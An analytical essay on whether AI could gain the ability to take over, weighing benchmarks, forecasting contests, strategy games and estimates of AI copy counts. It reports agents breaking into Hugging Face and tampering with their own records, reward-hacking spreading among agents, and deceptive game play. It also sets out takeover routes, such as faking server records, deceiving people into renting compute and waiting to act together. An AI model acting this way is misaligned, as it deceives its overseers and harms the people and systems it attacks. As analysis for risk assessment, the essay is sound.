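Evidence from outside the tests is harder to dismiss. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI had about 1,200 internal agents work on hacking tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got internet access without authorization, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Whatever led the agents to do this, they had the skill to break into a real company's systems. But one successful break-in at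 Hugging Face doesn't show how such agents would do against the best-defended targets, such as banks or armies.

AI also appears to be finding flaws in ordinary software on a large scale. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in vulnerability disclosures after Claude Mythos.

### Blocked access and missing ability

An ordinary customer who tried to measure hacking skill with Claude Fable 5.2 would get the wrong answer. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards, as TechSpot reported of the 5.1 versions. Only approved organizations can use Mythos. When Fable's safeguards flag a question about hacking, most Claude applications pass it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so the customer would be measuring that model instead.

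On tests where the safeguards rarely interfere, the two versions perform almost identically. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The safeguards reduce what outside users can do with the model, but Anthropic can run it without them. Takeover capability depends on what an AI could do, so the Mythos scores are the relevant ones.

Restricting access also works only until somebody else publishes a comparable model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight models in October 2026 scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier, roughly when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

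### Do the skills rise together?

Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking skill carried over from its other training. Outsiders can't check that directly, but they can see whether later models get better at hacking as they get better at other work. The table compares some of Anthropic's published results. The hacking scores are for the Mythos versions, and for Opus 5.5 without safeguards.

| Test | Fable/Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable/Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
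|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% | 20.8% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 42.5% | 51.4% | 41.4% |
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE v2) | 56.3% | 62.3% | 69.9% | 65.5% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 52.6% | 58.7% | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Hacking (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% | – |
| Finding known flaws again | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% | – |

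The three Anthropic models rank in the same order on every row. The models that are better at hacking are also better at software, science and paid work, as one would expect if the skills share a cause. But Anthropic probably built all three with similar methods, and it may have trained each new model harder on everything. The pattern is consistent with transfer but doesn't prove it.

The order is less consistent when the comparison includes another company's model. GPT-6 Astra beats Opus 5.5 at software engineering and scientific research but is slightly behind it on the two tests of paid work. The split is wider for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's test of tasks from its own work.

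A new benchmark, GDPx, tests AI on hacking and AI research as well as ordinary professions. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe its 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance, chip design, cybersecurity and recursive self-improvement. They rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering, so a model can have the best overall result and still be weak at one of the skills closest to AI research.

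Kan and colleagues chose fields where the best models would be most valuable, and deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. They point out that Fable 5.2 already costs more than many tasks are worth, which gives developers another reason to leave much ordinary work until later.

### Dangerous skills first

Compared with working professionals, AI in late 2026 was strongest at hacking and the engineering side of AI research, weaker at finishing ordinary projects, and weak at deciding what to study. This ranking is rough because nobody has given professionals in every field comparable tests, but it fits the developers' incentives. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is digital, it has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give a company a large competitive advantage. AI companies also have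 better data on their own work than on anybody else's.

AI became very good at hacking while it still failed most freelance projects. Its hacking skill seems to have come from programming, which is a small part of the economy, and from tasks that are easy to check. The argument from jobs is therefore wrong that AI will gain the dangerous skills because it can do most work. But AI could still become able to take over, and this could happen before it can do most jobs.

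AI's failures at ordinary work are evidence against premise 1, but it would be a mistake to take them as a reason not to worry, because an AI can break into a network without being able to design a clean chart. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first large-scale dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. It makes an exception for loss of control, which it says requires general intelligence. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capabilities implies otherwise, since an AI can meet it with only the skills that confer power.

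AI's lead in dangerous skills over ordinary work may also be short. On the Remote Labor Index, the ratio of successes to failures rose about 27-fold between October 2025 and November 2026. A further 13-fold rise would bring the automation rate to 90%, and would take about ten months at the same pace. Progress could be slower, because the remaining projects may be harder and the gain from first adding stronger scaffolding can't be repeated. But if AI catches up that quickly at ordinary computer work, the joint-arrival premise will be roughly right for hacking, with hacking a year or two ahead.

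## Whether strategic planning is a job like the others

Researchers can score AI research and hacking fairly quickly, but strategic planning is much harder to score and is the least tested of the three jobs. A strategist sets a goal that may be years away, works out which smaller goals would serve it, predicts what rivals will do, persuades other people to help, and changes the plan as news comes in, though that news is sparse and late. When a company buys a competitor, its directors may wait five years to learn whether the purchase was wise, and they never learn how the company would have done without it.

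### The case against AI as a master planner

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that AI will not gain control by outplanning people. They still expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and much of science, and they assume for the sake of argument that a single system could far outperform everyone across many fields.

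Barak and Edelman expect AI to have a large advantage over people in work that can be judged quickly, but a small one in long-range strategy. Engineers can test a bridge design before anybody builds the bridge, and a program or a scientific paper can also be judged on its own merits. Nobody can confidently judge a ten-year strategy for a company or a country until people have carried it out.

If so, an AI attempting a takeover would face people who had their own AI engineers, security experts and analysts. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI staff, the other run entirely by AI. The all-AI firm wins decisively only if it matters a great deal whether the chief executive is a human or an AI.

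They give several reasons to think it doesn't matter much. The main one is that the distant future is unpredictable, however clever the forecaster. A standard picture of chaotic systems shows why. Suppose that a small error e₀ in what a planner knows about the present doubles every T months, and that a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E. The forecast is then useful for

t = T log₂(E/e₀)

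months. A planner whose knowledge of the present is 1,000 times as precise gains only about 10 doubling times, because log₂(1,000) is about 10. If errors double every month, that is ten months of extra foresight, and another ten would require another thousandfold improvement. Barak and Edelman point to weather and economic forecasts, where complex models beat simple rules of thumb at short range but lose their advantage further out. An elaborate plan with many branches, like a chess program's sacrifice of its queen, pays off only if the planner can see far enough ahead.

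They also argue that societies don't choose leaders mainly for cognitive skill. Their evidence is the average scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, by later occupation:

| Occupation | Distance above the average man (standard deviations) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
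| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. If leadership depended mainly on rapid reasoning, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

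Another reason is that long plans are hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose that an AI is rewarded only at the end of a plan with H steps, and that each step has a chance p of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. If p is 5%, that is about 36% for 20 steps but only 0.6% for 100. After a dead end, a chess program can return to an earlier position and try a different move, but nobody can do that with a merger or a war.

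Barak and Edelman claim only that AI wouldn't be overwhelmingly better than people at long-term planning, not that it would be worse or unable to do it. Premise 3 could therefore be true even if they are right, because an AI as good as human strategists would be able to do the job. Their argument does more to weaken premise 4, specifically the version in which an AI wins by being far cleverer than its opponents. It has less force against Karnofsky's version, which relies on the number of AIs.

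### Replies to Barak and Edelman

The Swedish scores are weak evidence. In the LessWrong discussion, Edelman (writing as benedelman) agreed that the point about chief executives might be the essay's weakest. He added that good evidence on how much intelligence helps with long-term planning is very hard to find, and that this was a major reason for his uncertainty. The scores also rise steadily with firm size, as one would expect if cognitive skill did help.

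Leaders can have unremarkable intelligence scores even if more intelligence always makes a better leader. Suppose that leadership depends equally on 16 unrelated traits, such as cognitive skill, charm and stamina, and that firms choose the top person in every thousand on the total. The average leader would then be only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive skill, almost exactly the Swedish figure for large firms. But this invented example only partly supports the critics, because an AI that was average on the other 15 traits would need to be about 13.5 standard deviations above the human mean in cognitive skill to match those leaders' average total.

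Unpredictability also affects some plans much more than others. Money, computing power and allies are useful in almost any future, so a planner can collect them without knowing what will happen. A small advantage can also add up over many contests. A player with a 55% chance of winning each contest has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 independent contests, but still only a 55% chance if a single contest decides everything. So a small advantage in strategy would help much more in a long struggle for resources than in a sudden coup.

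An AI could also do more planning than a person. A chief executive might read a thousand pages of reports in a day, most of them summaries by people who have already decided what matters. An AI could read far more of the original records, simulate thousands of possible responses, and have copies of itself work on different parts of the plan. Barak and Edelman would answer that the human side can use AI for the same things. But then the human leader must either absorb and approve the results, which is slow, or mostly accept what the AI recommends, in which case the AI is doing the strategic planning even if the human is formally in charge.

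Relying on AI advisers would be worse if they had aims of their own, since people would be depending on them for protection against other AIs. Barak and Edelman hope to avoid this by using AI that pursues only short-term goals. That AI might include useful parts extracted from a long-term planner, though Edelman later conceded that extracting them would more likely than not be extremely hard.

The argument about training has also weakened somewhat. Pretraining rewards only very short-term predictions, but language models still learn a lot about long-run consequences from the history books and business reports in their training data. Writing a plan is a short task, and experts can compare the result with their own plans. An AI might therefore match good human strategists without practicing on a ten-year project. Far surpassing them would be harder, because the AI would have no better plans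 to learn from and experts might not recognize a better plan if they saw it.

### Forecasting against experts

Forecasting is the easiest part of strategy to measure, because every well-written question eventually has an answer. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score:

B = (1/N) Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability that a forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, leading models improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in about a year. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, were still ahead by 0.017. The institute extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026.

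It seems to have happened sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, it ranked above the median of the superforecasters' answers to each question. Many of those questions concern unusual events with few precedents.

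However, superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares constantly improving AI with people's performance from two years earlier. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for fall 2026.

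*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. By August 11, 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse than they would have done by copying that price, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. This is roughly what Barak and Edelman would predict if the best forecasts are already near the limit of what anyone can know. But a price that combines many people's opinions would be hard to beat even if that limit were far away.

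It is fairer to compare AI and human forecasters in a live contest where both answer the same questions. A live contest also prevents leakage, in which an AI tested on past events finds the answer while searching the web. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of published analyses, judged that earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters were not tested rigorously enough to rule out leakage or statistical noise.

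The forecasting site Metaculus has run several live contests between people and bots. In early 2026, its team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. The table shows the bot team's scores from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, where 0 means the teams were equally accurate and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

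| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots showed no clear progress for a year and then almost closed the gap with the professionals. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot, according to Metaculus. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the best human forecasters were still slightly better than the best AI, and expected AI to catch up in about six months.

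On this evidence, AI is about as good as expert teams at predicting events a few months ahead, which is an important part of strategy. But the spring questions all had answers by May, and a typical one was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, which doesn't depend on the bots' forecasts. A strategist has to predict opponents who hide their intentions and react to the strategist's moves. Metaculus also supplied the bots with their questions, while a strategist has to decide which questions are worth asking.

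### Games with opponents

Researchers have used board games to test AI against opponents for decades, and Diplomacy resembles politics more than chess does. Seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Programs first became superhuman at versions of the game without negotiation. In 2022 Meta's Cicero added negotiation by combining a language model with a planning engine built for the game. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the results as impressive negotiation along with a troubling tendency to deceive.

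Payne tested general-purpose language models in simulated nuclear crises, without a planning engine of that kind. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made a move more aggressive than the model had chosen.

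There were 21 games, three of them between copies of the same model. In the other 18, the models' wins and losses were:

| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

The models did several things that strategists do. When little was at stake, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which made its opponents trust it. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of its moves. GPT-5.2 was restrained and easy to exploit in games without a deadline, but when there was a deadline, it could turn on opponents who had learned to expect restraint.

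The models also made serious mistakes, especially when an opponent's behavior changed. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left, but it mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness and lost when GPT-5.2 escalated. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's repeated false alarms might conceal a real strike, then predicted that no strike would come. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing badly, although eight of the available actions were concessions and being able to concede is an important part of strategy.

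These games can't show how the models compare with human strategists, because the models played only against each other, and half of all results would be wins however well they played. The sample is small too, since a player with a 50% chance of winning each game would win at least 8 out of 12 about 19% of the time. Payne's setup also gave the models a list of possible actions and made them think about the opponent before every move, while a real strategist has to come up with options and consider the opponent unprompted. On the other hand, much stronger models were available by late 2026.

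Payne reports that an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was presented, and they did not properly account for differences between opponents. Those models are now old, so the result is more useful for deciding what to test than for judging what AI can do today.

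Models also differ widely in simpler games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players both do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) analyzed almost 32,000 decisions by language models in tournaments of this game. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when that was disastrous. So how well a model competes may depend as much on its developer's training choices as on its general ability, which makes it harder to infer strategic skill from skill at other work.

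### Winning people over and running a business

Most strategies need other people's help, and Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence is much use in getting it. Their example is trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But people do get bones away from dogs, which can't follow an argument, by training them or offering something better. Some people are also much more persuasive than others, and people can get better at persuasion with practice.

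A controlled study can measure part of this skill by randomly assigning people to talk with an AI or another person and comparing how much their opinions change. Such a study is a good test of winning an argument with a stranger but a poor test of recruiting an ally, who may have to make sacrifices for months and ignore warnings from friends. People also choose leaders partly because they trust those leaders to share their interests, and many would distrust an AI from the start. An AI could avoid some of that distrust by working through a human who gave the orders in public.

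Running a business tests more of the job at once. An AI agent in charge of a shop has to set priorities, bargain with suppliers, remember its commitments and deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. But it sees the sales figures every day, and courts and police prevent rivals from destroying the business by force, so sensible routines may be enough to make a profit. Success would be better evidence of competent management than of skill at strategy. Success in a simulated shop would be even weaker evidence of that skill, because the customers behave only as the designers imagined.

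A better experiment would build on Barak and Edelman's two firms. Researchers could give pairs of similar firms the same AI staff, put a person in charge of one and an AI in charge of the other, and compare them after several years. Luck would decide many of the results, so if the AI-led firm had a 60% chance of winning each comparison, researchers would need about 150 pairs to have a good chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss. Training an AI on the outcomes of real strategies is difficult for the same reason.

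### Whether managers need to be strategists

An AI could probably do most managerial work without being a good strategist. Much of a general manager's work is scheduling, budgeting, hiring and handling complaints, where mistakes usually show up within weeks. Barak and Edelman group middle managers with engineers and scientists as workers AI might replace, and distinguish them from the leaders of companies and countries. A firm could automate everything below its board and still have people choose its long-term goals.

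However, the firm's AI would learn a lot from this work. It would see which projects failed, which suppliers broke their promises and how rivals responded to a price cut. Records of those decisions would also provide the kind of training data that strategic planning lacks. Ngo expected AI to learn the chief executive's job by generalizing from other work, and management is the work closest to it. The board might depend on the AI's summaries and recommendations long before it formally handed over any decisions. But competing for customers would only partly prepare the AI for a contest with governments and armies.

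A takeover might also require less strategic skill than the argument from jobs assumes. An AI that was far better than people at hacking could choose a plan with short steps whose results it could check, such as breaking into computers and using them to run more copies of itself. Extra computing power would be useful whatever happened next, so the AI wouldn't need to foresee events years ahead. If its other advantages were large enough, it might not need to be better at strategy than a competent manager.

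## From doing each job to being able to take over

Companies hire AI researchers, hackers and strategists, but none of those jobs produces control over humanity. Even if an AI did all three well, premise 4 would still require a way to turn these separate skills into power over people who resist.

The biggest technology companies and armies already employ thousands of experts in computing, security and planning, yet none of them could subdue everyone else. Katja Grace makes a related objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where she rewrites the usual argument for AI risk with corporations in place of AIs. Corporations pursue goals that differ from those of people in general, and they can do things that no individual can, yet few people expect one to destroy humanity. A defender of the argument might answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them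 from inside, or that corporations aren't clever or coherent enough. Grace replies that the argument about AI then has to mention those differences.

AIs differ from human workers in several ways that could help them take over. A company can make another copy of an AI for the price of running it, whereas a human expert takes decades to raise and train. An AI may also think faster than people. And if all the copies have the same aims, none of them will leak a takeover plan or refuse to take part, whereas some human employees would. The best-known defense of premise 4 for AIs of roughly human ability relies mainly on the number of copies.

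### Hundreds of millions of copies

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky's essay in Cold Takes infers that whoever trains the first AI able to do everything a remote worker can do will already have enough computing power to run an enormous number of copies. The essay relies on a report by Cotra that estimates how much computation such an AI would need. It assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation used for training could run this many copies for a year:

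10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million

That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the US armed forces with their reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Training doesn't use up the computers, so the copies could keep running after the first year. They could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to run more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions.

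Both inputs are guesses, chosen to fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. The computing power assumed for running each copy is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, and using the central estimate for this input alone would cut the number of copies to about 32 million. Karnofsky says that using the report's central estimates throughout would give more copies, but human-level AI would arrive later.

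The result depends on how much more compute it takes to train the AI than to run it. An AI might reach human level only by thinking for a long time before each step. If an hour of human-level work then took 100 times as much compute, the same computers could support only about 3 million workers.

Critics also doubt that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within a year. A manager who suddenly received a million recruits would have to decide what each should do and how to check the results. Some research divides up easily, but new drugs still have to go through trials and new weapons still have to be manufactured. Rival governments would also be watching, and might build their own AIs or attack the computers running these ones. However, AI might help with the management, and Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't require every copy to be useful.

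In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes fewer copies that each work much faster. Based on the projected size of computing clusters in about 2027, he expects the computers that train a powerful AI to be able to run millions of copies of it. Each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If speed translated directly into output, three million copies at 30 times human speed would do the work of about 90 million people. But the ranges are wide enough that the same calculation gives 10 million people for one million copies at 10 times human speed, and 500 million for five million copies at 100 times.

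An AI that thinks faster often won't get proportionally more done because, as Amodei acknowledges, it has to wait for the physical world and other software to respond. But at 30 times human speed, it could finish in a day a line of thought that would take a person a month, and 30 people sharing the work usually couldn't finish it that quickly.

Amodei's AIs are also far more skilled than Karnofsky's. Each is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and together they form what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He concludes that if this country chose to, it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". That conclusion depends on the AIs' skill as well as their number, so it doesn't carry over to an AI that does most jobs about as well as a typical employee.

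Grace agrees that quantity matters. AIs that together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over, and AIs as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. But Grace objects that the usual argument doesn't establish where real AIs would fall between these extremes, or how much of their work would go toward a takeover instead of the tasks people gave them. Even a small share could be a lot of work. If 1% of the work of 90 million people went toward a takeover, that would equal the work of 900,000 people, about nine times the number Grace gives for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

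### Combining skills in secret

A takeover would be harder than any of the jobs whose skills it requires, because the AI would have to combine those skills in secret and against opponents. A professional hacker who tests a bank's security has the bank's permission, can ask colleagues for help, and can fail without anyone trying to shut the project down. Morris and colleagues point out that complex catastrophic actions, such as planning a biological attack, usually require reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge together rather than one narrow skill.

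Secrecy makes reliability especially important. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains how an average score can hide unreliability. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed on 70% of the tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. The first kind of agent could build a plan out of steps it always gets right, but the second would soon make a visible mistake.

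Narayanan's team measured how consistent agents were, how well they handled small changes, whether they could tell when they had failed, and how much damage their failures did. In models from three leading companies over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose only five or ten percentage points.

Having more copies can also make a plot harder to keep secret. Suppose each copy involved has a one-in-a-million chance per day of doing something that exposes the plot. People would see about three slips a day if 3 million copies took part, and about one a year if 3,000 did. So a plot might have to stay small until it no longer needed to be secret, which would give up much of the advantage of numbers.

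Karnofsky doesn't think the AIs would need perfect secrecy. They could mostly behave well while people gave them more and more work, and act only when they had a real chance of winning. Some AIs would misbehave earlier and get caught, but people might treat these cases as isolated incidents and keep using AI. Revolutions often develop similarly, because rebels avoid hopeless attacks and wait for a chance to act together.

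The AIs would still need somewhere safe to run, because people could attack or switch off the places with most of the computers. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might hack their owner's servers and fake the records, so that the staff saw profitable work while the machines did something else. They might also use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent buildings and computers for them. These would officially belong to humans, so the authorities might not notice anything unusual. Such a headquarters could grow until attacking it would bring unacceptable losses, as attacking many small countries already would.

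Keeping human-level AI rare wouldn't remove this danger. A single AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, then recruit a few people and use the money it made to run more copies. Hacking skill would matter most here. Karnofsky admits these scenarios are speculative. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had some of the necessary skills, but people discovered the break-in.

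A jagged profile might also protect people. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven AI may be unable to carry out a complex plan across several fields without people to fill its gaps. Those people could also oversee it, so it is arguably less likely to escape human control than an AI with an even profile. But unevenness helps only if the AI lacks a skill that a takeover requires.

People might also fill a gap without knowing what the work was for. Another model might fill it too, since models differ in their strengths, and a team of them could have fewer gaps than any one member. The gaps may also be temporary, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge.

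### Which side the other AIs take

Barak and Edelman point out that an AI attempting a takeover would face people who had AI of their own. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or governments doesn't protect people if the AIs on every side act together against them. The relevant comparison is then between the total number and resources of the AIs and those of humanity.

A simple headcount illustrates how much depends on the other AIs. Suppose that there are A AI workers and H human workers, that all are equally effective, and that a share f of the AIs rebel. If the remaining AIs defend people, the rebels outnumber the defenders only when

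f > 1/2 + H/(2A)

With 20 billion AIs and 5 billion people, more than 62.5% of the AIs would have to rebel to outnumber the people and the remaining AIs. If the other AIs did nothing, the rebels would need more than 25%. With Karnofsky's initial 320 million copies, people would outnumber the AIs even if every AI rebelled. But headcounts don't decide real conflicts. Spreading a disease may be much easier than stopping it, in which case a small minority of AIs could be enough.

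Copies of one model are likely to respond to the same situation in similar ways, so they might act together more easily than strangers do. But two copies that act alike will still compete with each other if each is trying to make its own employer rich.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence on how behavior spreads between AI agents, based on 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat,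 34% of the agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, along with honest agents. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating reached 30% after three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, it stayed at 12%.

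These experiments are good evidence that agents can behave much worse together than alone, but they show very little about a coordinated revolt. The agents copied a shortcut that helped each with its own task. They didn't have to agree on a goal, divide up the work, keep a secret or overcome an opponent. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule.

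The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So defenders who used several models might be safer than those who relied on one.

The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to a revolt, because the agents coordinated it themselves. But they were all working inside OpenAI, so they didn't have to win over AIs that worked for someone else, as they would have to in a coordinated takeover.

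### Ability and power

An AI could have every skill a takeover requires and still lack the power to carry one out. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They expect that people and organizations will keep most of the control and that more and more human work will consist of directing AI.

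Grace illustrates the difference by comparing a genius in the Stone Age with an average American today. The genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from knowledge other people have built up and from systems such as banks and the internet. How much anyone benefits from these depends on whether they have, for example, money, legal rights and people who listen to them. An AI that owns nothing and earns money only for its owner might do brilliant work for years without gaining any power.

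Like Barak and Edelman, Grace questions how much intelligence helps people gain power. Carlsmith describes intelligent agency as an extremely powerful force, but by Grace's figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. One could reply that people are too similar in intelligence for such comparisons to reveal much. Grace answers that the range of human ability can be wide, since chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but not world champion level until 1997.

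These comparisons are weaker against Karnofsky's scenario, because a person with an IQ of 130 can't make a million copies of themselves. Grace also concedes that AIs would probably absorb humanity's knowledge and coordinate better than people do. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but not overwhelmingly likely.

In the AI as Normal Technology lecture, Narayanan describes a race between people who use AI and AI acting alone. He argues that someone from the ancient past would find us superintelligent because of our learning and tools, and that AI is another tool. He also argues that many limits on what AI can achieve lie outside the lab. Clinical trials for a new treatment, for example, often take 10 to 15 years, and better reasoning doesn't remove the need for them.

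Narayanan doesn't think people will win this race automatically. Keeping AI from owning and running companies would take laws and political effort, and competition may push people to allow it instead, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. The gap between AI's ability and its power therefore protects people only as long as they choose to keep such limits in place.

This also means takeover capability depends on an AI's circumstances. The same model might be able to take over a country where AI runs the power grid and the military drones, but not one where people approve every important action. Tests of skill alone can't show whether premise 4 is true.

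### Chips, electricity and factories

Every copy of an AI runs on chips that people manufacture and electricity that people generate. If people stopped this work, the AIs would eventually stop running. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes tracking when this dependence ends. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, with their supporting machines and factories, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

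Cotra's essay in Planned Obsolescence describes how much this would take. Just to stay switched on, the AIs would need robots to repair the power grid and data centers. They could run more copies on existing chips for a while by making their software more efficient. To grow further, they would have to mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to replace scarce materials and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

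To be self-sufficient, an AI would need robots as well as skill. It might be able to run a power station through robots, but it would still depend on people to run the station until someone built and installed those robots.

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that physical work will be very hard to automate completely. Robots can walk and dance, but they still can't reliably pick up an object without crushing or dropping it. They also break down much sooner than human bodies, which can work for decades and heal small injuries. Lee expects companies to keep using specialized machines that do 95 to 99% of a job, with a person to carry the parts over or fix the machine.

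Frequent repairs could require a lot of people. Suppose AIs depend on a million robots, and that one technician can repair 50 a week. If each robot breaks down once a week, the AIs need 20,000 technicians. If each breaks down once a year, they need fewer than 400. Robots could do some of the repairs, but only if they had good enough hands.

Lee also doubts that AIs would have all the necessary knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of what the workers know, such as which settings a particular machine needs, may not be written down anywhere.

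Cotra thinks the main problem with today's robots is probably their control software, which better AI could improve. Companies have a strong reason to train AI on the work of chip factories, because they need far more chips. An AI that learned quickly could work out the rest by reading and experimenting, even if it did the work badly at first. Cotra also thinks very advanced AI might avoid ordinary robots by inventing small, self-copying machines partly based on biology. Lee thinks such technology might take decades to develop.

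### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency leaves out how productive the AIs would be without people. In another essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones by what would happen to a field if all the people left:

| Milestone | What would happen without people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI would keep the work going, though perhaps very slowly |
| Parity | The work would slow down less than it would without AI |
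| Supremacy | The work would speed up |

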